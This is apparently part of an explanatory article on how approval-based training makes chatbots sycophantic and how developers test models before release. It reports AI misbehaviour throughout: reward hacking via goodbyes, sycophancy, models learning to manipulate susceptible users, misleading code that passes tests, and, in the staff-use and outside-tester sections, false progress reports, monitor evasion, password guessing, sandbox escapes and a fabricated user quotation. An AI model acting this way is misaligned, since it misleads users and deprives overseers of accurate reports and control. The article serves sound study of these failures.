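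The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People tend to heart the message that closes a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both heart-trained versions learned to close conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when it couldn't interpret the user's message. Meta reports visible reward hacking only in that version, but in one of its examples comparing the 0.1 version with the baseline, the 0.1 version replies to a user's greeting by saying how nice it was to chat and wishing them a wonderful day.

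The drops in helpfulness are better stated as 0.07 and 0.25 points than as percentages, because only differences between reward model scores are meaningful. On the usual Bradley-Terry scale, if the gap were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the 0.1 version's about 52% of the time and to the 0.3 version's about 56% of the time. Meta had also used the helpfulness reward model in training, so its scores were not an independent check.

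The smaller rise in hearts is also less secure than Meta's significance test suggests. The test treats every prompt as independent, although Meta randomised users, and one user can give many hearts. The 9.7% rise amounts to about 1,097 hearts per million prompts against 1,000, which gives a p-value of 0.034. Correlation within users reduces the effective sample by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ introduced in the previous section. The result stops being significant at the 5% level once that factor passes about 1.17, as it would with ten prompts per user and a correlation of only 0.02. The 28% rise would remain significant up to a factor of nearly 9.

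### How approval becomes agreement

Hearts mostly changed the chatbot's tone, but training for approval can also change a model's factual claims. Suppose a user writes, "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon. What else can you see from up there?" One answer corrects the mistake and another goes along with it. A rater might prefer the second because it is friendlier, or because they also believe the wall is visible from the Moon.

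Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preferences like these make a trained model agree more. In the notation used earlier for the ideal solution, agreement with a false belief rises if

average of e^(reward/β) among agreeing answers > average of e^(reward/β) among correcting answers

When training is gentle (a high β), the outcome depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. When training is harder, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can determine the outcome.

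For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake and 80% correct it. Every correction scores 1.0. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0.6, and the remaining tenth are charming enough to score 2.0. The corrections have the higher average, 1.0 against 0.74, so a team that looked only at average rewards would expect training to reduce sycophancy. With β at 1, agreement does fall slightly, from 20% to 18%. With β at 0.25, it rises to 59%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are the charming kind.

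The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If the model almost always corrects a particular mistake, it produces few answers that agree with the mistake for training to reinforce, so a model that reliably gets the facts right changes less.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person is the most likely to share any mistaken belief in the prompt. They did not test this, but if they are right, it is a particular problem for training on the hearts and thumbs that users give to answers.

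### Does preference training make models more sycophantic?

Researchers had documented sycophancy well before it drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, even tentatively, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When asked "Are you sure?" after answering, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

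Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features and measured how well each feature predicted the annotator's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's odds of being chosen by much. Annotators also favoured truthfulness.

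Optimizing for those preferences had mixed effects. Using Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. But Claude 2 gave more biased praise and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed. It already showed some sycophancy when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

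Later work on preference data casts some doubt on the simple explanation that people reward flattery. Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The paper applied this grader to Anthropic's data, votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Meta's Community Alignment data.

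| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer to such claims lost slightly more often than it won. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's focus on differing values may have led its annotators to weigh values more explicitly. The three datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who was rating.

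A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect, because reinforcement learning magnifies small differences in reward. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions, each paired with a user's wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. Over all the questions, a version trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version it started from.

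*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. The researchers tested 13 versions of small open models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured the odds by which the model favored its own answer over a wrong one, and how much those odds fell when someone endorsed the wrong one. A user's claim that divides the odds by 7 would overturn a correct answer favored by 3 to 1, but not one favored by 20 to 1. A model can therefore change its answers less often after training because it has become more certain, even though users' claims shift its odds as much as before.

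Yao and colleagues found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent from base models, but every later version did it more than its base model. Two of those versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the sole cause. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsidering the evidence. These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

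AI judges can introduce the same bias without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used each rubric to train a small Llama model, and trained another copy with a rubric that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposing ones. The gap is modest, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and when they chose 20 values at random, the effect went in both directions. But for the selected values, the gap grew throughout training and appeared in all 20 cases.

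### How sycophantic are current models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time, so differences of a point or two between models mean little, but the wide range shows that modern training doesn't inevitably produce heavy sycophancy. The 14 models don't include the newest releases. The messages are also harder than those in ordinary use, so the rates don't measure how often everyday answers are sycophantic.

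The models' inappropriate agreement was highest with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, averaging 34%, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Chatbots that remember their users often supply this kind of context, although real memories are less complete than these invented profiles.

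### People approve of advice that harms them

Sycophancy would be easier to remove if people disliked it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people dislike it. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Eleven models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

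The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues set up one version of the chatbot to affirm users about as often as commercial models did, and another to challenge them.

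After the live chat, people who had used the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

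Making the replies sound warmer or more machine-like did not significantly change people's judgement of the dispute, and neither did labelling them as written by a human or an AI. Removing exclamation marks and emojis would therefore probably do little to reduce this harm, because it comes from the verdict in the reply.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism but included no neutral reply, so they can't separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of being challenged. They also measured what people intended to do just afterwards, not whether anyone apologised in real life. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who came away more confident may have been right. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the community had already judged against the person.

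Anthropic found a similar pattern in the ratings its own users give. *Who's in Charge?* looks for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

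The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it isn't explained by a shift towards personal topics, which tend to get warmer ratings.

Ratings were lower when people had noticed the harm. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often with signs of regret, had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. The share was higher than average when users had come to believe something false. Users who regret following advice can give it a thumbs-down, but those who still believe a false story don't see that anything went wrong.

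These data are observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also used 360 invented prompts, designed to bring out the problem, to test a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using this model to choose the best of up to 32 answers didn't much change how often the harmful kind appeared. The model was therefore less skewed than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

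### Raters who can't see the mistake

People can also approve of a bad answer because they can't tell it is bad. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to a user's misconception, one that corrected it with an explanation and one that argued for it persuasively. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's preference model scored the persuasive falsehood higher 45% of the time.

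*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested what happens when training exploits this weakness. The researchers used ordinary preference training, without a reward designed to be exploited, and compared evaluators' verdicts with known correct answers before and after training. The model's answers became more convincing but not more correct. On programming tasks, the model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

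Training a model to win approval can raise its approval rate without making it more accurate. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct both before and after training. Evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers throughout, but the share of wrong answers they approve grows from 40% to 60% because the mistakes have become harder to spot. Overall approval then rises from 65% to 75%.

The models in that experiment are now two years old. Since then, verifiable rewards have replaced human raters in much of the training for programming and mathematics, though a wrong program can still pass an incomplete set of tests. AI judges haven't removed the problem either, as the checklist experiments with a weak judge showed.

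### Can a model learn to target susceptible users?

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

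Reinforcement learning raises the model's expected reward for each conversation, but doesn't require the model to treat two users alike. If one person's messages contain signs that flattery will earn a thumbs-up and another's don't, the highest-scoring model flatters only the first person.

Averages hide this kind of behaviour. If quality falls from 90% to 20% for 2% of users and stays the same for the other 98%, the overall figure drops by only 1.4 percentage points, and a test without any susceptible users will show no drop. A developer has to test for it deliberately, with simulated or recorded conversations from people who are likely to be at risk.

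Williams and Carroll describe two fixes that may seem promising: continuing safety training and using AI judges to filter out problematic answers. But if a filter catches only blatant manipulation, subtler manipulation can still earn the reward.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and may be easier to manipulate than real people. Later studies of deployed models have found the two main components of this behavior, but only separately. Anthropic's ratings show that real users often approve of conversations that put them at risk, and the profile experiment shows that models agree more with users when given information about them. Neither study shows a released model singling out vulnerable people because training rewarded it for doing so.

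### Which remedies have been tested?

| Remedy | Test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give approval a low weight | Live test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | Smaller loss of helpfulness at 0.1 than at 0.3, but "bye" still nearly tripled |
| Count approval only when helpfulness is high | None; the same study proposes it | Unknown |
| Tell the preference model that the user wants the truth | Best-of-n test by Sharma and colleagues | Fewer sycophantic answers than with the ordinary preference model |
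| Subtract a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs | Best-of-n test by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), according to Shapira and colleagues | Sycophancy fell |
| Reward longer-term outcomes | None; *Who's in Charge?* proposes it | Unknown |
| Ask for ratings later | None in these studies | Unknown |

Giving the reward a low weight is the easiest remedy, and Meta considered 0.1 a healthy balance. But, as the business-plan example showed, the weight alone doesn't determine a reward's influence, so the right weight may differ between models.

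If training counts approval only when a response scores high on helpfulness, approval of a goodbye should count when the user is leaving but not when the user has just said hello. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, participants rated the affirming advice as better, so if the helpfulness score were based on their ratings, approval won by flattery would still count.

Another easy change is to tell the preference model that the user wants the truth. Sharma and colleagues did this by starting the conversation it was scoring with a request for truthful answers and an assistant's agreement to give them. When Claude 2's ordinary preference model picked from 4,096 answers by a model instructed to be sycophantic, about 75% of its choices on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced that to about 25%. Adding the request helped, but the preference model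 still did much worse than the perfect judge.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the earlier example with β at 0.25, subtracting 0.43 from the reward of every agreeing answer would bring agreement back from 59% to the original 20%. They haven't trained a model with this penalty. Applying it would require a detector that identifies when a user is wrong and when an answer endorses the mistake, and training would then favour any endorsements the detector missed.

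Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest changing the data instead, by recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the cases where users are wrong. They examined existing labels and did not train a model on rebalanced ones.

Rewarding longer-term outcomes could help where ratings capture only a moment's pleasure, but how well this works depends largely on which outcomes are chosen. Meta names retention and trust as signals to explore next. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirming advice made people trust the chatbot more and be more willing to return to it, but less inclined to repair their relationships. Training on retention and trust could therefore reward the same behaviour as hearts do, with a longer delay. Outcomes closer to the user's own aims, such as whether a dispute ended well, would be better targets, but they are much harder to collect and depend on many things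 besides the chatbot.

A delayed rating could be a practical compromise. A chatbot could ask a week later whether its advice had helped, when the pleasure of agreement had faded and the user had seen some of the consequences. The low ratings from people who regretted acting on Claude's advice give some reason to expect this to work. But many users would ignore the question, and those who replied might not be typical. Delayed ratings would also miss people who still believed something false, and most Claude users who had acted on a distorted belief showed no sign of doubting it.

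## How do people test a model before release?

A model trained to win approval will usually do well on a test that measures the same kind of approval. Developers therefore put a candidate model through several tests with human judges, which differ in who the judges are and what they ask the model to do. The table lists the tests in their usual order, but they overlap, and employees may be using the model weeks before the other tests end.

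| Test | Who takes part | What they record | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side comparison | Annotators | The better of two answers | Broad shifts in quality or style | Rare failures, and faults both answers share |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff | Notes and examples | Odd habits and changes of tone | How common those habits are |
| Expert grading | Specialists | Scores and specific faults | Polished work that a professional couldn't use | Most everyday requests |
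| Adversarial testing | Contractors, security staff, outside experts | Which attempts succeeded, and how bad the result was | Harmful behaviour under pressure | Attempts nobody thought of |
| Staff use | Employees | Informal reports and activity logs | Faults in long, real tasks | Problems of users unlike the staff |
| Early access | Selected customers | Results on their own work | Poor fit with other companies' needs | Customers nobody selected |
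| A/B test | Randomly assigned users | Ratings, complaints, return visits | Changes in what users do | Slow, rare or unnoticed harm |

### Side-by-side comparison

Annotators see two answers to the same prompt, one from the current model and one from the candidate, and pick the better one. Suppose the candidate wins 540 of 1,000 comparisons, a win rate of 54%. The typical error due to chance is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) = 0.016

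or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two of these errors in each direction, from roughly 51% to 57%. The candidate is probably better on these prompts, but its lead could be anything from 2 wins in every hundred comparisons to 14. Pinning down the win rate to within one point would take about 9,600 comparisons.

This calculation treats the comparisons as independent. If they come from only 100 prompts, with ten annotators judging each, verdicts on the same prompt tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.2, the correction used earlier for repeated users makes the 1,000 comparisons equivalent to about 357 independent ones. The interval then runs from 49% to 59%, so the candidate may be no better. A team with money for 1,000 judgements learns more about the win rate from more prompts than from more annotators per prompt.

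Annotators shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, because those who expect the new model to be better may rate its answers higher. This blinding works only if both answers appear in the same format and at the same speed, and it can fail when annotators recognise a model's writing style.

The order in which answers are shown also affects which one people choose. If people choose the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a candidate model whose answer always comes first will get a 55% win rate without being any better. Randomising the order for each comparison removes this advantage on average.

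A model's reported win rate depends on how the developer counts ties. Suppose the candidate wins 440 comparisons, loses 360 and ties 200. Its win rate is 44% if ties count as losses, 54% if each counts as half a win, and 55% if the developer drops them. All three methods are legitimate, but anyone comparing two models' win rates has to check that the developers treated ties the same way.

Length is harder to deal with. Suppose the 540 wins break down like this:

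| | Comparisons | Candidate's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's answer is longer | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| Candidate's answer is shorter | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 540 | 54% |

If the candidate's answers were longer half the time and shorter half the time, and its win rate in each case stayed the same, its overall win rate would be 50%, so its whole lead could come from writing more. But some answers are longer because they include something useful, so correcting for length can also remove a real improvement. Annotators can help settle this by marking whether the extra text was useful.

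Even a fair comparison gives every prompt the same weight, so a candidate that writes slightly better emails on 60 prompts but gives a dangerous drug dose on one will win easily. Public voting sites run a similar comparison using prompts their visitors submit.

### Hands-on testing and expert grading

In hands-on testing, staff can follow up a hunch, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't allow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how the company tested the model, was its first to include a section of staff impressions. Anthropic added the section because formal tests often fail to capture a model's character. Staff supplied outputs they found striking, revealing or amusing. A collection like this can show that a model has a habit but not how common the habit is, because people save the memorable outputs.

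In expert grading, professionals judge finished work by the standards of their field. For example, a developer might have the current model and a candidate model each draft 50 contracts. Experienced lawyers then score each draft against what they would expect of a junior colleague and note specific faults, such as a missing clause or contradictory terms.

The two models could get the same score on a multiple-choice law exam and still differ widely in the lawyers' grading. If the lawyers would accept 35 of the current model's drafts but only 20 of the candidate's, the developer learns of a difference that the exam missed and can use the notes to see what to fix. The result applies only to contracts, so the gap might be smaller or even reversed in a field such as accounting.

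Experts can misjudge the work they produce with a model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card on a trial in which specialists had 16 hours to complete a research scenario using Claude Mythos 5.2. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. But no report from this kind of trial has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders found that the model cited literature of only shallow relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were. The participants' testimony is good evidence that the model saved time, but grading was needed to show how impractical the work was.

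### Why people still grade when AI judges are cheap

Using an AI judge to compare a candidate model with the current one a million times can cost less than hiring a small panel of experts. However, the judge may share the candidate's weaknesses. For example, a judge that would leave a necessary clause out of a contract may also fail to detect that the candidate's draft lacks it.

An AI judge may favour its own work or that of related models, and Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. In April, Anthropic had run its automated behavioural audit twice, once with Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. The overall trends between models were the same both times,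 and Anthropic saw no sign that either judge favoured itself. But both judges were Claude models scoring Claude models, so this check could not reveal a bias towards the whole family.

More AI judgements don't correct a bias of this kind. Suppose experts would prefer the candidate in 46% of comparisons, which makes it worse than the current model. An AI judge agrees with every win but mistakes a tenth of the losses for wins. It will report a win rate of

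46% + 0.1 × 54% = 51.4%

With 100,000 judgements, the 95% interval extends only 0.3 points on each side, so the developer would be very confident in the wrong winner. To discover the problem, the developer has to have experts grade a random sample of the same pairs. The developer can then use the experts' verdicts to correct the judge's total, and repeat the check whenever the judge or the candidate changes.

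### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testers try to make a candidate model behave badly. Anthropic uses crowd workers for some of this testing and gives models to government bodies and other outside groups to test for the most serious risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. Some testers also get a version without safety training, so they can distinguish what the model can do from what it would refuse to do.

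Testers record each attempt, whether it succeeded and how much harm it could have caused. The success rate depends heavily on whether they count attempts or scenarios. In September, Anthropic used attacks that professional testers had prepared to test whether malicious web pages could hijack Fable 5.1 while it used a browser. With the usual defences switched off, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.6%) succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios (9%). The scenario rate is a better guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

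In 21 of the 29 successes, an older Claude model had taken over the session, because Anthropic automatically sends some of Fable's requests to other models. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed most of these successes.

None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded once Anthropic turned on its strongest defences. That is reassuring, but a true success rate of up to about 0.3% could still have produced no successes, even if the attempts were all independent. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, so attacks designed for Fable 5.1 might work better.

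### Company staff as the first users

Staff use a candidate model for their own work, often in sessions longer and messier than any tester would set up. Before they start, the developer can learn a good deal from how the model behaved in training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and flagged anything surprising, and researchers read the summaries and related transcripts. The researchers found that in about 0.05% of training episodes, the model had tried to get round network restrictions and download data that would let it skip the task.

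A similar review of Mythos 5.1 found a fault in its training. Researchers reading transcripts noticed that some tasks began at a login screen but gave the model no password, so training rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then tested its released models and the new one on fresh tasks with the same obstacle, and every model tried to guess the login every time. An audit found that about half of Anthropic's training environments for computer use rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible. Anthropic withdrew those environments from future training runs until it could improve them. It had missed the problem partly because it had checked the environments with older models that weren't capable enough to find the shortcuts.

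Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model version as soon as its test results during training looked good enough. In February 2026, it added a 24-hour check for Mythos Preview, because it feared that a model this capable could damage the company's own systems. During the check, only a small group could use the model, and not in everyday tools that let a model run commands and change files. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, reviewed recent training behaviour and tested whether the model would steal secret keys or a copy of itself. Research leaders reviewed the resulting recommendation before lifting the restrictions.

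The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal anything, even under pressure. But it sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. It was also better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing.

Staff then ran into a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the check caught none of the most concerning behaviour. Long working sessions are hard to simulate, a small group can't reproduce the variety of work across a company, and the one-day limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Rare behaviour would have been hard to find in any case. A team needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, and a person or a program then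 has to recognise it. Anthropic still considered the check worthwhile and said it would repeat it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a review before internal deployment among the company's processes.

Once staff start using the model, their informal reports show which faults interfere with work. The most common complaint about the final Mythos Preview was that it kept working on a task when it should have waited for a person. Staff had also found earlier versions' technical writing so dense that even specialists struggled to follow it. Their praise needs more checking than their complaints. The April card, as quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, describes early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed these up, the contributions appeared to be real but smaller than staff had thought, and some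 turned out to be the model reliably carrying out a person's plan.

Anthropic also has automated systems review logs of internal use, because staff don't notice every incident. In September, these systems found that Fable 5.1 had needed a user's approval before deleting something and had made up a quotation from the user. Anthropic says that incidents like this, in which the model works around a restriction, occurred in under 0.01% of the responses it monitored. But a long task can involve hundreds of responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and incidents were independent, about 2% of tasks with 200 responses would contain at least one. The figure also excludes incidents the monitoring missed.

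The newest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In September, Anthropic had listed impossible tasks among the situations its automated audit covered too thinly. Such tasks matter because a model that can't finish a task by permitted means may try forbidden ones. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review of the November card lists separate sections on impossible tasks, escapes from test environments, and testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the new model was less likely to break out of such environments in controlled tests.

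Controlled tests are also becoming harder to trust. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure based on signals inside the model. Those signals suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. Real staff work is a useful check because it has none of the flaws that reveal a simulated scenario.

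### Early access and live tests

Selected customers and reviewers test a model on work that a developer's own employees don't do. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and tried it on every practical task its writers could think of, using more than 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer. This is good evidence of how the model performs on those tasks, but early testers know which model they are using, and the developer chooses the testers.

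Results from this stage often appear in launch announcements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists successes from prerelease testing, such as a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. It also reports that testers found the models clearer than their predecessors. Such a list shows what a model can do at its best, but a customer deciding whether to rely on the model would also want to know how often it failed at similar tasks.

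A lack of bad reports from a small pilot means little. Outside partners who tried Mythos Preview reported no serious alignment-related incidents, while Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in its own, much wider use. The partners may have had a better version, but they also used the model less, so they were less likely to encounter rare faults.

In an A/B test, the developer tries the candidate model on users who weren't selected for their skill or enthusiasm. The developer should randomly assign each user, rather than each message, to a model so that a conversation doesn't switch models halfway through. Because the assignment is random, any difference in ratings, complaints or return visits comes from the model or from chance.

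But a live test is a poor way to look for serious harm. If a candidate would seriously harm one user in 50,000, a test with 20,000 users has a 67% chance of harming none of them, so the developer would see no problem. A week-long test also can't reveal a dependence that takes months to develop, and it may measure users' curiosity about a new style more than a lasting preference for it.

### Outside testers

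Developers also give candidate models to outside organisations to test. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has tested several Claude models before release. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to establish the limit of the model's abilities, but METR saw it misread subtle instructions and, in open-ended research, prioritise the wrong information.

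METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning. It based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for interview. METR also ran a small number of its own tests. An outside group can be more sceptical of a company's evidence than the company would be, but it can't reproduce 212 benchmark results in ten days.

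The November assessment of Mythos 5.2 shows other limits. METR tested a version labelled "Model 3 Early" and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch. It judged the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic did not pay for the work but could review and edit METR's draft, although METR approved the final text.

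Outside testers have found problems that developers missed. One partner testing Fable 5.1 saw it read files outside its permitted area in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same, unnoticed. Anthropic rated the incident as minor, but acknowledged that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, had caught this and other recent cases. The most serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a security exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which is no longer its standard practice.

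The public doesn't learn everything that outsiders find. Before publishing the September card, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the draft accurate but pointed out two further observations that the card covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that both came from external partners, that it needed their approval to describe them, and that neither was as concerning as the incident with the files.

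Money and access also affect how independent a tester can be. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's science and independence. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to embed evaluators at Anthropic. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from government or a pooled fund, but that neither source exists yet.

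OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch. It was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but Constantin notes that it named no partner and set no terms of access. The terms matter because an outsider who tested only the finished Mythos 5.1 could have seen it guess passwords, but would have needed the training records to learn that Anthropic had been rewarding it for this.

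## What do blind public votes on unreleased models measure?

A developer can also test a candidate model with members of the public. The best-known site for this opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any prompt and gets two answers, marked A and B, from models the site has picked. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after the names are visible don't count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

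### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes at once, which gives every model a rating even if some pairs have never met. Its ratings work like those in chess:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. With a 20-point gap, it should win about 53%, so two models several places apart on the leaderboard can be nearly indistinguishable in use.

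As with reward model scores, only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so no rating would change if every model improved equally. The ratings also would not show that voters had become harder to please, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues they have, because a stricter voter judges both answers more harshly. Only the "both are bad" button provides any information about absolute quality.

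### Testing under a code name

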